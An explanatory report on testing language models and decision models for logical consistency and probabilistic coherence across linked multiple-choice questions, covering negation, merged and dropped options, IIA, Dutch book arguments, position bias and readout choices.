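# Logical consistency across related multiple-choice questions in language models

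## Linked questions, accuracy and consistency

Some multiple-choice questions are logically connected, so the answer to one limits which answers to the others can be true. If Madagascar lies in the Indian Ocean, it also lies in "the Indian or the Pacific Ocean", so a model that accepts the first statement and rejects the second contradicts itself. A model is logically consistent when its answers fit these connections, whether or not the answers are correct. Researchers test this by deriving several questions from one original and checking the answers against each other. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides logical reasoning in language models into logical consistency and the ability to solve a single hard logic problem.

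### How a multiple-choice test scores a model

Each item in a multiple-choice test has a question, a set of options and a key, which is the option the test's makers recorded as correct. A program sends the question and options to the model, extracts an answer from the response and compares it with the key. Accuracy is the share of items on which the answer matches the key. Blind guessing on four-option items scores 25 per cent on average, so a model's accuracy is evidence of knowledge only if it is clearly higher than that.

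The answer to a multiple-choice question is usually one letter. When an item has more than one correct option, the answer is a set of letters that must match the whole key, which is much harder to guess. For such items, *MMDM* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions, defines the chance level as one divided by the number of possible sets of the correct size. If two of four options are correct, there are six possible pairs, so a guesser succeeds one time in six. This assumes the guesser knows how many letters to pick; otherwise, there are fifteen non-empty sets to choose from.

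A model can also answer with a probability for each option. *GLiDE* (2026) gives the example of a program that must decide what to do about a parcel that arrived damaged, and needs an answer such as refund 0.64, replace 0.21, escalate 0.11, ask for more information 0.04. To compute accuracy, testers take the most probable option, here the refund, as the model's choice.

Probabilities that sum to one over the options rest on the assumption that exactly one option is right, and they are misleading when that is false. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), the options included two passages that were both needed to answer a question. One gave the birth date of a person named Rubin and the other gave Sharapova's. All three models in the study put more than 0.90 on the Rubin passage and less than 0.10 on the other. A program that kept only high-probability passages would have discarded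 one of the two it needed.

An ordinary language model writes text, so a tester who wants probabilities has to choose a readout, which is a method of getting an answer or a probability from the model. One common readout uses the probabilities that the model computes for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) before it writes one. If the prompt labels the options A to D and stops just before the answer, the next-token probabilities of the four letters can serve as probabilities of the four options. For yes/no questions, Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, added up the probabilities of the likely tokens that spell "yes", did the same for "no", and rescaled the two totals to sum to one. They also tried a different readout on the same model, asking it to write down its probabilities. A tester can also ask the same question many times and count how often each answer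 comes up.

These readouts can disagree. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) cites earlier work in which the first-token probabilities favoured a different option from the one the model would have written. When Li and colleagues compared answers to a statement and its negation, the same model's answers were more than twice as inconsistent under the first-token readout as under stated probabilities. A consistency score therefore depends on both the model and the readout, and a comparison of two models under different readouts may mostly reflect the difference in readouts.

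Much of the evidence from 2026 concerns decision models, which take a question with a list of possible answers and return one probability per answer instead of text. TypeSafe AI released a commercial one, Jev, in September 2026, and Tang and Zheng found 28 papers on Jev and similar systems from one week of that month. The d3 family, which also answers questions about images, has open weights and comes in sizes up to 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). According to *DecisionPivot* (2026), the smaller d3 models are themselves versions of a language model, Qwen3.5, with an added output layer for decisions.

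### Five questions from one item

The question "In which ocean does Madagascar lie?" has the options Atlantic, Indian, Pacific and Arctic, and the correct answer is Indian. Merging two options, removing one, and asking about one option directly gives four more questions. Together, the five form a linked question set. The last two columns of the table show how two imaginary models might answer them.

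| Question | Options | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Atlantic; Indian; Pacific; Arctic | Atlantic | Indian |
| Two options merged | Atlantic; Indian or Pacific; Arctic | Atlantic | Atlantic |
| One option removed | Atlantic; Indian; Pacific | Atlantic | Indian |
| Is it true that Madagascar lies in the Indian Ocean? | yes; no | no | yes |
| Is it true that Madagascar does not lie in the Indian Ocean? | yes; no | yes | yes |

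Model 1 gets all five questions wrong, but its answers are consistent, since all of them would be correct if Madagascar were in the Atlantic. Model 2 gets three of the five right, including the original question, so it would get full marks on a test that asked only that question. But some of its answers contradict each other, and each contradiction counts as a violation. It places Madagascar in the Indian Ocean in the original question but chooses "Atlantic" from the three options in the merged question, and it marks both a statement and its negation as true.

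Model 2's answers split into two groups. Three place Madagascar in the Indian Ocean, while the other two would both be correct if it lay in the Atlantic. Each group is consistent on its own, so logic alone gives no reason to prefer the larger one, and finding out which is correct requires checking a map.

A model's accuracy can seem to improve on the derived questions just because the question has changed form. Blind guessing is right one time in four on the original, one in three on the merged question and one in two on the yes/no questions. Merged options also need their own scoring rule. Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, count an answer as correct if the most probable option contains the keyed one. They choose which options to merge or remove without looking at the key, so they sometimes remove the correct option. They leave those questions out of the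 accuracy calculation because no correct answer remains. They can still check consistency, because the remaining options should keep their relative standing whether or not one of them is correct.

Comparing a model's probabilities across the same five questions gives a finer test. Suppose that on the original question the model gives 0.05 to Atlantic, 0.80 to Indian, 0.10 to Pacific and 0.05 to Arctic. The merged option "Indian or Pacific" should then get 0.90. The yes/no question about the Indian Ocean should get 0.80 for "yes", and its negation should get 0.20 for "yes". Removing Arctic should raise the probability of Indian slightly, to 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. Coherence, this stronger form of consistency, means that all the probabilities for a linked set could come from one probability distribution.

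Comparing only the letters a model chooses misses many failures of coherence. If the model gives the merged option "Indian or Pacific" a probability of 0.60, it still picks that option, and its chosen answers agree. But 0.60 is lower than the probability it gave to "Indian" alone, and in a valid probability distribution "Indian or Pacific" must be at least as likely as "Indian".

### Repeatability and majority voting

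The word "consistency" has other uses in this literature, which cause confusion. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the field and found no agreed definition. Some authors made up their own and others gave none. Companies also use the word in other senses. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) described Jev as more consistent than language models, meaning that it returns similar answers for similar inputs. A model could do that and still accept both a statement and its negation.

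Repeatability, the tendency to give the same answer when the same request is repeated, is perhaps the property most easily mistaken for logical consistency, which involves several questions rather than one. Model 2 in the table could return the same five answers on every run, and those answers would still contradict each other. Jev is almost completely repeatable. In one of the studies that Tang and Zheng reviewed, 4 of 510 labels changed on an identical repeat, and in another at most 1.33 per cent of decisions changed between two runs on 300 questions.

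The two properties interact, since random variation can produce small violations that have nothing to do with logic. If the probabilities a model gives to a statement and to its negation each vary by a percentage point or two, their sum will differ slightly from one even if the model has no systematic fault. The noise floor is the violation that a consistent model would still show for this reason. Li and colleagues estimated it by putting every question to Jev twice, and found that Jev's violations on negated statements were about five times as large, so noise explains only a small part of them. Novikova and colleagues warn that testers of text-writing models often sample at a high temperature, which makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often and can make it look more inconsistent than it normally is.

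"Self-consistency" most often refers to a technique for raising accuracy by majority vote. A program sends the model the same question many times, with enough randomness that the reasoning differs from run to run, and keeps the most common final answer. If six runs out of ten end with "Indian", two with "Atlantic" and two with "Pacific", the program reports "Indian". The vote makes the answer to that question more stable and often more accurate, but it does nothing to make it consistent with the answers to related questions. Ten runs on "Madagascar lies in the Indian Ocean" may give six "yes" answers and four "no", and ten runs on the negated statement may split the same way, so the program reports "yes" to both. Cheng and colleagues mention that some authors also use "self-consistency" to mean the absence of contradictions between answers, which is logical consistency.

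### Why researchers test for consistency

The main advantage of a consistency test is that it can prove a model wrong without an answer key. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is false. Cheng and colleagues report that LLaMa-2 70b answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether an albatross is not an organism. However, the test does not identify which answer is false, and the absence of a contradiction does not prove that the answers are correct, as Model 1 shows.

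It also depends on the questions being logically connected in the way the tester thinks they are. In another example from the same survey, a question-answering model called Macaw agreed that a magpie is a bird and that a bird has wings, but denied that a magpie has wings. These answers are contradictory only if "a bird has wings" means that every bird does. Most people would say that Macaw made a mistake, but partly because they already know that magpies have wings.

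Answer keys take labour to produce and can be wrong. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) set aside 93 of their test items after concluding that the recorded answers were disputed. Jev's answer differed from the key on 76 of them. On 68 of those 76, it matched the answer given in most runs of Qwen3.8-27B, a different model that reasoned at length before answering. An accuracy score would count all 76 as errors. A consistency test needs no key, so it avoids this problem, but it cannot detect an error that the model repeats in every version of the question.

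Consistency also matters for a practical reason, which decision models have made more pressing. Software increasingly acts directly on a model's probabilities, for example by flagging a claim when its probability passes some threshold or sending a case to a human when the model seems unsure. Li and colleagues describe a system that gives 0.7 to the statement that the evidence supports a claim and 0.6 to the statement that it does not. A program with a threshold of 0.5 will file the claim as supported if it asks whether the first statement is true, but as unsupported if it asks about the second. The old argument from betting also applies. Anyone who treats the two probabilities as fair prices for bets that each pay 1 if the statement is true will pay 1.30 for a pair of bets that returns exactly 1.

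Such clashes are more likely to matter because of how developers use these models. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, the documentation for Jev, advises developers to split a broad judgement into several narrow questions and combine the answers in code. It also says that the model evaluates each question in isolation. Combining answers works best when they are consistent, but a model that processes each question separately cannot use the other questions to keep its answers consistent. TypeSafe acknowledges, in a statement cited by Li and colleagues, that answers to separately asked questions need not satisfy relations of this kind. Ordinary benchmarks would not reveal the problem because they ask each question in only one form.

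## Which relations between answers must hold

The relations between answers in a linked question set follow from two assumptions, that exactly one of the original options is correct and that every question gives the model the same information. A single probability distribution over the original options can express the model's uncertainty, and that distribution determines the answer to every derived question. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) describes this in terms of possible states of the world. Exactly one answer is correct in each state, so the probabilities of the answers must sum to one. Related questions concern the same states, so their probabilities must come from the same distribution.

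The rules for chosen answers are weaker than the rules for probabilities. When only correctness counts, the best choice is the most probable option, and the best reply to a yes/no question is "yes" when the probability is above one half. A choice shows which option ranked first but not by how much, so most of the rules for choices are implications that hold in only one direction.

Suppose that one of three students wrote an unsigned note, and that a model assigns probabilities of 0.40 to Ana, 0.35 to Ben and 0.25 to Carl. The table lists each relation for probabilities and for choices, ignoring ties.

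| Relation | Probabilities | Chosen answers | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Each option keeps its probability in any order | Same option in any order | No option refers to another's position |
| Merging and splitting | "Ben or Carl" gets the sum of Ben and Carl | If the chosen option is inside the only merged option, the merged option wins | Options are exclusive |
| Dropping | The remaining probabilities are divided by their total | If the dropped option was not the chosen one, the choice stays | The question and the evidence stay the same |
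| Negation | "Ana" and "not Ana" sum to one | "Yes" to exactly one of the two | The negation covers every other case |
| Single options | The "yes" probabilities of all options sum to one | "Yes" to at most one option | Options are exclusive and leave nothing out |
| Monotonicity | A broader statement is at least as probable as a narrower one | "Yes" to the narrower requires "yes" to the broader | The narrower implies the broader |
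| Yes/no and multiple choice | Same probability in both forms | "Yes" to an option requires choosing it from the list | Options are exclusive and leave nothing out |

### Order, merging and splitting

The order of the names is not evidence of who wrote the note, so it should not affect the answer. The model should choose the same option text even when its letter changes. If Ana moves from A to C, a model that answered A should now answer C. Options such as "both of the above" are an exception because moving them changes their meaning.

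Additivity holds because Ben and Carl cannot both have written the note. The merged option "Ben or Carl" should therefore get 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. If that option is split again, the two probabilities must sum to 0.60, but the total alone does not determine what each one is.

A coherent model should therefore change its choice. It picks Ana from the original list but "Ben or Carl" after the merge, because the merged option has a probability of 0.60 against Ana's 0.40. The two answers cannot both be true, but the model is not inconsistent, because each is the best available answer to its own question. A tester who counts every such clash as inconsistency will penalize a model for being unsure.

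One rule does hold for choices when a tester merges two options and leaves the rest alone. A coherent model either repeats its original choice or picks the merged option, but never switches to a different single option. For example, if the model originally picked Ana over Ben and Carl, and the tester merges Ana with Ben, the model must now pick "Ana or Ben". Ana already had at least as much probability as Carl, and the merge can only add to it.

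Even this rule can fail when the tester merges other options too. With a fourth student, Dora, the probabilities might be 0.40 for Ana, 0.05 for Ben, 0.30 for Carl and 0.25 for Dora. The model chooses Ana from the original list. If the new options are "Ana or Ben" and "Carl or Dora", their totals are 0.45 and 0.55, so the model should choose "Carl or Dora". The rule holds under every grouping only if the original choice has a probability above one half. A tester who sees only the letter the model chose cannot check this, and so can apply the rule only to questions with a single merged option. A vision model broke the rule in that simple case when Noh and colleagues asked it the guitar question covered in a later section.

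### Dropping an option

If the tester removes Carl and still asks for the one correct answer, the model should answer as if Carl were known not to have written the note. Ana and Ben together had 0.75, so their new probabilities should be 0.40/0.75, or about 0.53, and 0.35/0.75, or about 0.47. This renormalization divides both probabilities by the same total, so the odds between Ana and Ben stay at 8 to 7. The requirement that these odds stay the same is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), or Luce's choice axiom in the study of choice probabilities. IIA is separate from order invariance. *Prism-1* (2026) points out that sorting the options before every request makes their original order irrelevant but does not make the odds stable.

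Renormalization is a poor test when the dropped option had nearly all the probability. Li and colleagues note that Jev returns probabilities to two decimal places. If it gives 0.98 to the dropped option and 0.01 to each of the other two, rounding alone could hide odds of nearly 3 to 1 between them.

For choices, the corresponding rule comes from the economic theory of choice, which studies how a person's picks from different menus should relate. It requires that an item selected from a menu is still selected from any smaller menu that contains it, as worded in *The Satisfiability Problem for Boolean Set Theory with a Choice Correspondence* (Cantone, Giarlotta and Watson, 2017). Herman Chernoff proposed the rule in 1954, and Amartya Sen later named it property alpha. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2021) illustrates a violation with a story attributed to the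 philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. A diner offered apple or blueberry pie picks apple, but switches to blueberry on hearing that there is also cherry.

Applied to the note, alpha requires a model that picks Ana from three names to pick her again when Carl is removed. It requires nothing when the tester removes Ana. A coherent model should then pick Ben, the second most probable name, but a tester who saw only the first choice cannot know which name was second.

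"Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives" (IIA) refers to more than one condition. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) uses the name for the rule about choices. Holliday and Pacuit repeat an older warning against confusing that rule with a condition of the same name in Kenneth Arrow's theory of voting. In this report, IIA always means the rule about odds.

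That rule is stronger than alpha. If the odds between the remaining options stay the same, the most probable option does too, but a model can keep its top choice while the odds change a lot. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes this pattern in language models that answer survey questions. Asked how important family is in life, a model might give 84 per cent to "very important" and 7 per cent to "not very important". When the researcher removes "not at all important", which had very little probability, the figures might become 75 and 15 per cent. Alpha holds because the top choice is the same, but the odds have fallen from 12:1 to 5:1. The probability of "very important" also fell when it should have risen slightly, because the rule divides each remaining probability by their total, which is below one.

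Alpha is still worth testing when only choices are available. Kalai and colleagues recall the standard result that if someone picks one option from every possible subset of a list, a single fixed ranking explains all the picks if and only if they satisfy alpha. A linked question set rarely covers every subset, and when some are missing, a model can pass every alpha check even though no ranking fits its picks. Cantone and colleagues give an example with three options, x, y and z, offered only in pairs. The choices are x over y, y over z, and z over x. No pair contains another, so these choices don't violate alpha, but any pick from all three options would contradict one of them.

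### Yes/no questions about the same options

Li and colleagues used yes/no questions about items with three labels, exactly one of which applies. They asked whether each label applies, whether it does not apply, and whether either of the other two applies. In the example, the questions about Ana are "Ana wrote it", "Ana did not write it" and "Ben or Carl wrote it". They also asked one multiple-choice question per item.

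Suppose exactly one of Ana, Ben and Carl wrote a text. "Ana wrote it" and "Ana did not write it" cover every case and cannot both be true, so their probabilities must add up to 1, a relation called negation complementarity. If a model gives the first statement 0.40, it must give the second 0.60. "Ben or Carl wrote it" is true in the same cases as "Ana did not write it", so it must also get 0.60. Comparing the model's probabilities for these last two statements tests whether wording the claim with "not" changes its answer.

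When the model considers the three names one at a time, the "yes" probabilities should be 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, which sum to one. All three are below one half, so a coherent model answers "no" to each name and "yes" to each negated statement, even though the probabilities imply that one of the three people wrote the note. Answering "yes" to two names would be inconsistent, because two mutually exclusive statements cannot both have a probability above one half.

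The yes/no and multiple-choice questions should agree in the same way, with both giving Ana a probability of 0.40. If the model answers "yes" to a name, it must also choose that name from the list, since an option with a probability above one half must be the most likely. It can choose a name without answering "yes" to it, as with Ana, whose 0.40 is below one half. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applies similar rules to other answer formats. If a model picks an option, it must not strike that option out when asked to eliminate wrong ones, and it must not give any other option more weight when asked to distribute weight over them.

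Monotonicity follows from additivity. The probability of "Ana or Ben" is the probability of "Ana" plus a number that cannot be negative, so it is at least as high as the probability of "Ana". Monotonicity is a much looser requirement than additivity. If "Ana" has probability 0.40 and "Ben" has 0.35, monotonicity allows any probability from 0.40 upwards for "Ana or Ben", while additivity allows only 0.75. Monotonicity also applies more widely, to any two statements where one implies the other, even if they do not come from a list of exclusive options. Living in Paris implies living in France, so a model should never assign a higher probability to someone living in Paris than to that person living in France.

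### "And", "or" and "neither"

Compound options join statements that can be true together. "The cup is red and full" is true if both parts are true, "the cup is red or full" if at least one is, and "the cup is neither red nor full" if both are false. If the statements exclude each other, as "Ana is the sole author" and "Ben is the sole author" do, joining them with "and" produces an option that is always false.

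The probabilities of the parts limit the probability of the compound but do not determine it. Suppose the model gives 0.6 to "red" and 0.7 to "full". "Red and full" cannot exceed 0.6, the smaller of the two. It must also be at least 0.3, because 0.6 and 0.7 add up to 1.3 and the probability of "red or full" cannot exceed 1. Once the model gives a probability for "red and full", those of "red or full" and "neither" are determined. If "red and full" gets 0.4, then "red or full" must get 0.6 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.9, and "neither" must get 0.1.

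A tester can turn the limits on "and" into an equation by also asking how likely the cup is to be full if it is red. Matta and colleagues use the product rule, by which the probability of "red and full" equals the probability of "red" times the probability of "full" given that the cup is red. If the model gives "red" a probability of 0.6 and "red and full" a probability of 0.4, it should answer the added question with two thirds.

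Choices again follow one-way rules. "Yes" to "red and full" requires "yes" to each part, and "yes" to either part requires "yes" to "red or full". But a model can coherently accept "red" and "full" while rejecting "red and full", for example if it gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4. A list that offers both "red and full" and "red or full" breaks the assumption of one correct option, since both are true of a full red cup. The options "red and full", "only red", "only full" and "neither" avoid this problem.

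### The Dutch book argument

The best-known argument that probabilities should obey these rules is the betting argument mentioned earlier, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti. It treats the model's probability for a claim as the price at which the model should be willing either to buy or to sell a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to construct one against anybody whose prices break the axioms of probability. The axioms are that probabilities lie between zero and one, that a certain truth has probability one, and that the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities when A and B exclude each other.

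In the Madagascar example from the previous section, the model gave 0.80 to Indian and 0.10 to Pacific, but only 0.60 to the merged option. An opponent sells the model separate bets on Indian and Pacific for 0.90 in total and buys a bet on the merged option from it for 0.60. The table shows the model's gain or loss on each bet.

| Madagascar lies in | Indian, bought at 0.80 | Pacific, bought at 0.10 | "Indian or Pacific", sold at 0.60 | Total |
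|---|---|---|---|---|
| the Indian Ocean | +0.20 | −0.10 | −0.40 | −0.30 |
| the Pacific | −0.80 | +0.90 | −0.40 | −0.30 |
| the Atlantic or Arctic | −0.80 | −0.10 | +0.60 | −0.30 |

The loss in every row is 0.30, the difference between the merged option's probability and the sum it should equal. If the merged option's probability were too high instead, the opponent would reverse the bets. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved the converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets at fair prices can guarantee a loss for someone whose prices obey the axioms.

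The argument has well-known weaknesses. A guaranteed loss requires someone to place the bets, and the incoherent party can refuse them. The philosopher Alan Hájek observed that reversing the bets guarantees a gain, which would be 0.30 for the model in the table, so the same logic could support incoherence. He repairs the argument by letting people accept bets at fair or better prices. Coherent people can then have guaranteed gains too, but only incoherent people are open to guaranteed losses. For software that acts on probabilities, it doesn't matter whether there is an opponent. The useful part of the argument is probably that the model gives the same event two prices, 0.90 and 0.60.

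A stricter version of the axioms, which gives every necessary truth probability one, would be too demanding for a test because a model would have to know all of mathematics to be coherent. For example, a model asked which of 391, 397 and 403 is prime might give 0.6 to 397, the correct answer. The model would still be incoherent under the stricter axioms, because it is a necessary truth that 397 is prime. The encyclopedia entry argues that an intermediate probability can be more reasonable for somebody who has not worked out the answer. The relations in this section avoid this problem because they depend on how the questions relate to each other, not on which option is correct.

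### When a relation does not bind

Most exceptions arise because the options violate the assumption of one correct answer. If two options can both be true, adding their probabilities counts the overlap twice. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.90 to needing one passage to answer a question, 0.90 to needing another, and 0.85 to needing both. It should then assign 0.95 to "at least one of the two", whereas adding the first two probabilities gives 1.80.

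A list that omits cases causes a different problem: the multiple-choice and yes/no forms can disagree even when the model has made no mistake. If the options for Madagascar were only Atlantic, Pacific and Arctic, a well-informed model should answer "no" to all three yes/no questions, but the multiple-choice form would still require probabilities that sum to one. According to Li and colleagues, TypeSafe AI makes this point about Jev, saying that a multiple-choice question is relative to its options while a yes/no question is absolute. Li and colleagues therefore include in every question the same definition of the three labels and a statement that exactly one applies. Negation complementarity and monotonicity do not need this precaution, because they hold whether or not the list is complete.

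Many tests ask for the best answer when several are partly true. The Moon is the best answer to "What causes the tides?", but the Sun contributes as well, so a model can choose "the Moon" from the list and also correctly say "yes" when asked whether the Sun causes tides. The relation holds again if the second question is "Is the Sun the best answer in this list?", because a model that chose "the Moon" should then say "no". The relation is harder to repair when two options are merged, because "the Moon or the Sun" is a new answer whose quality need not be the sum of the qualities of its parts. A reader might find it more complete than "the Moon", or vaguer.

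The word "or" can also mean "one or the other but not both". On that reading, "the cup is red or full" is false of a full red cup, and a model may accept "red" while rejecting "red or full". The two readings differ only when both parts are true, so the ambiguity doesn't affect merged options that exclude each other. For compound options whose parts can both be true, the tester has to specify which reading applies.

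A relation must also follow from the questions themselves, not from a fact that the model may lack. Matta and colleagues compare a model's confidence on a two-step question with its confidence on the second step alone, after supplying the correct answer to the first. They assume that the shorter question is never harder, so confidence should not fall. But suppose a model gives probability 0.9 to Lee having directed a film and probability 1 to Lee having been born in Seoul. Asked where the film's director was born, it gives "Seoul" 0.9. If the real director was Silva, the second step becomes "Where was Silva born?", and the model may spread its probability evenly across the options. Its confidence then falls because it was wrong about the director, even though its probabilities are coherent. Some of the violations that Matta and colleagues count may be mistakes of this kind.

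Dropping an option also has exceptions, because the meaning of a question can depend on the list of options. "Which of these rivers is the longest?" is a different question once a river is removed. Suppose a model assigns three rivers probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 of being the longest, and ranks the second river next in every case where the third is the longest. With the third river removed, the second has a probability of 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60 of being the longer of the two left. The model should switch from the first river to the second, which is coherent even though it violates both IIA and property alpha. The same applies to questions about the largest, the earliest or the odd one out. Adding an option is riskier still because the new one might be correct, so Noh and colleagues take the added option from a different item and treat it as wrong.

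The list of options can also be evidence about the answer. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) retells an example by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in which a customer offered steak or fish orders fish. The waiter then remembers that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, and the customer changes to steak. This violates alpha, but the customer has a good reason, because only good restaurants serve frog's legs and a good restaurant can be trusted to cook steak well. In one of Sen's examples, a guest takes a pear from a tray with several pears and one apple, but would have taken an apple if there had been two, because it is rude to take the last fruit of its kind.

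Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish the two cases. The customer learns something about the steak from seeing frog's legs on the menu, while the rule against taking the last apple cannot be stated without mentioning what else is on the tray. The question about rivers resembles the apple case. A question about the year a bridge opened, with the options 1931, 1932 and 1957, resembles the steak case. Someone who does not know the answer may guess that the test writer invented one of the two close years as a decoy for the other, and so favour 1931 and 1932. Without 1932 that hint is gone, so the odds between 1931 and 1957 can reasonably change.

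Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded from such cases that the idea of purely internal consistency is "essentially confused", because nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without knowing the chooser's aims or values. This objection has less force for factual multiple-choice questions than for choices of fruit, because the aim is known to be picking the correct option. For example, the correct answer to which ocean Madagascar lies in does not depend on the other options listed.

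Saying that the list changed the evidence should not excuse every violation. Kalai and colleagues show that if each menu may have its own ranking of the options, some set of rankings explains any pattern of choices, so the excuse means little without limits. For a four-option item, three rankings are always enough. They suggest counting how many rankings an explanation needs, and the restaurant customer needs only two. A tester can instead remove most of the excuse in advance by leaving the full list in the prompt and stating that one option is wrong, so that the model still has whatever hints that option gave.

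## Building linked question sets and scoring violations

The relations hold only under certain conditions, so a tester has to do much of the work before querying a model. The steps are to choose suitable items, generate the variants, balance the order of the options, choose a readout and repeat identical requests. Skipping a step usually makes a model look less consistent than it is, though a poor set of checks can also make it look more consistent.

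### Choosing items and generating variants

Many benchmark items do not have exactly one correct option. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) describes published items with wrong keys, several correct options, ambiguous wording or missing context. One item asks how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and doing better. The options are "relieved", "accomplished" and "proud", and the key is "accomplished", but Ash could easily feel all three, so a model that answers "yes" to each would not be committing a real violation. Balepur and colleagues recommend the checklists educational testers use to write questions. They think a language model could apply parts of these checklists, preferably with a person reviewing the result.

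The prompt should then state that exactly one option is correct, in the same words for every question in the set. Negated questions also need careful wording. Li and colleagues used medical items whose original answers were yes, no and maybe, and renamed them affirmative, negative and inconclusive to avoid asking "is the label not no?". They also wrote "Is it true that the label is not X?" instead of "Is the label not X?", because English speakers often use the second form to suggest that the label is X.

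A program should draw the variants at random without access to the answer key. If every merged option contained the correct answer, a model could do well by always picking the merged option, and the test would miss violations among the wrong options. Noh and colleagues made eight questions from each item: three orders of the original options, two merges of a random pair, one split of all the options into groups, one question with an option dropped and one with an option added. For example, the item "How many curtains are in the image?" had the options 2, 0, 3 and 1. One merge offered 3, "2 or 1" and 0, the split offered "0 or 3" and "2 or 1", and the added option was "television". Their program shuffled the options again for each variant. When borrowing an option to add, it rejected any whose text matched or contained one of the item's own options.

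Some designs need an answer key. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested whether adding an option changes the odds between the correct answer and its strongest rival, so they had to identify both. They found the rival in a separate run and never used that run's answers as measurements. They also fixed every item, every added option and the analysis code before the first measurement.

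The separate run matters because random variation affects which option looks strongest. An option that scored unusually high once will probably score lower the next time, even if the list stays the same. Selecting items by the size of their violations causes the same problem. Noh and colleagues reported results for a "hard" quarter of their items, where the untrained model had the largest violations, and warned that part of any improvement over that model was regression to the mean.

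### Balancing the order of options

A model with a bias toward early positions can seem to break additivity. Suppose the bias adds 0.10 to the first option's probability. The original list starts with Ana, who gets 0.50 instead of 0.40, while Ben and Carl share the other 0.50. The merged list starts with "Ben or Carl", which gets 0.70 instead of 0.60. The merged option appears to have 0.20 too much, although the model would be coherent without this bias.

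The size of the effect varies widely among current models. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, asked 1,700 graduate-level and legal exam questions with the options in eight different orders, and also eight times in the original order. Jev 1.13 changed its choice at least once on about 15 per cent of the questions when the order stayed fixed and on about 41 per cent when it varied, so most of its instability came from the order of the options. For six language models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, most of the instability came from random variation, and reordering added only 2 to 7 percentage points to the changes that repetition already produced. One open imitation of Jev gave identical answers in all eight fixed-order runs, but when the order changed, it switched to a wrong answer at least once on 23 per cent of the questions it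 had initially answered correctly.

Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy. When Song and colleagues reversed the options, Jev 1.14 lost 113 correct answers, gained 120, and switched from one wrong option to another on 176 questions. In total, 409 answers changed, but the number of correct answers rose by only seven.

This limits what we can conclude from studies that compare accuracy by position. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) placed the correct answer under the same letter throughout MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and repeated this for each letter. With direct answers, the gap between the best and worst letters was 15.3 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the small model's gap to 5.1 points. In Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points, so testers should not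 assume that a result in English carries over to other languages.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) counted the answers that changed when the options were shuffled once. The share was 0.5 to 6.2 per cent for frontier models and 25 to 30 per cent for small ones. Gains and losses were about equal, which suggests random variation rather than a preference for a position. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Song and colleagues, who used eight orders instead of two and so gave each model more chances to change its answer.

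The usual remedy is to ask each question once per rotation: ABCD, DABC, CDAB and BCDA. Every option then appears once in every position, and averaging the four answers cancels a constant preference for a position. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, derive two measures from such rotations, neither of which needs a key. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes between rotations. The positional skew is the standard deviation, across letters, of how often the model picks each letter on those questions. Their product equals the standard deviation of letter choices over the whole test:

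overall unevenness = flip rate × positional skew

A model with a flip rate of 0.40 and a skew of 0.05 therefore has the same overall unevenness, 0.02, as one with a flip rate of 0.10 and a skew of 0.20. The first model changes its answer four times as often, so it would probably produce far more false violations in a consistency test. Ok and colleagues also found that flips concentrate on questions where the top two options have similar probabilities.

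Option positions need to be balanced separately for each variant because merging options shortens the list and adding them lengthens it. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models choose earlier options more often as the number of options grows. A correction estimated on the original list may therefore be wrong for a longer one.

### Choosing a readout

First-token probabilities, stated probabilities and repeated samples measure different things, and each can produce false violations in a different way. Suppose a model is about to begin its answer with "The label is …" and gives the first token "The" a probability of 0.90, "yes" 0.06 and "no" 0.04. Rescaling "yes" and "no" to sum to 1 gives "yes" 0.60, but this uses only a tenth of the original probability, and the model's full answer may well be "no".

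The problem is worse when it affects some kinds of question more than others. Li and colleagues found that the probability Qwen3.8-27B placed on the answer tokens before rescaling fell below 0.8 on 1.5 per cent of the plain and negated questions, but on 29.8 per cent of the questions of the form "is the label either X or Y?". Noh and colleagues found a similar gap when they scored the full text of each option. An untrained model placed 93 per cent of its probability on the listed options in original questions but only 44 per cent in splits. It often gave "8" more probability than the listed option "5 or 8". In such cases, rescaling can make a model seem to violate additivity when part of the problem is that it does not answer in the required format.

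Stated probabilities avoid this but are coarse. The same Qwen model's 960 stated answers took only eight distinct values, and 70 per cent of them were either 0.95 or 0.05. A pair such as 0.95 and 0.05 sums to exactly one, but that may be more because the model reuses a few values than because the two answers closely agree.

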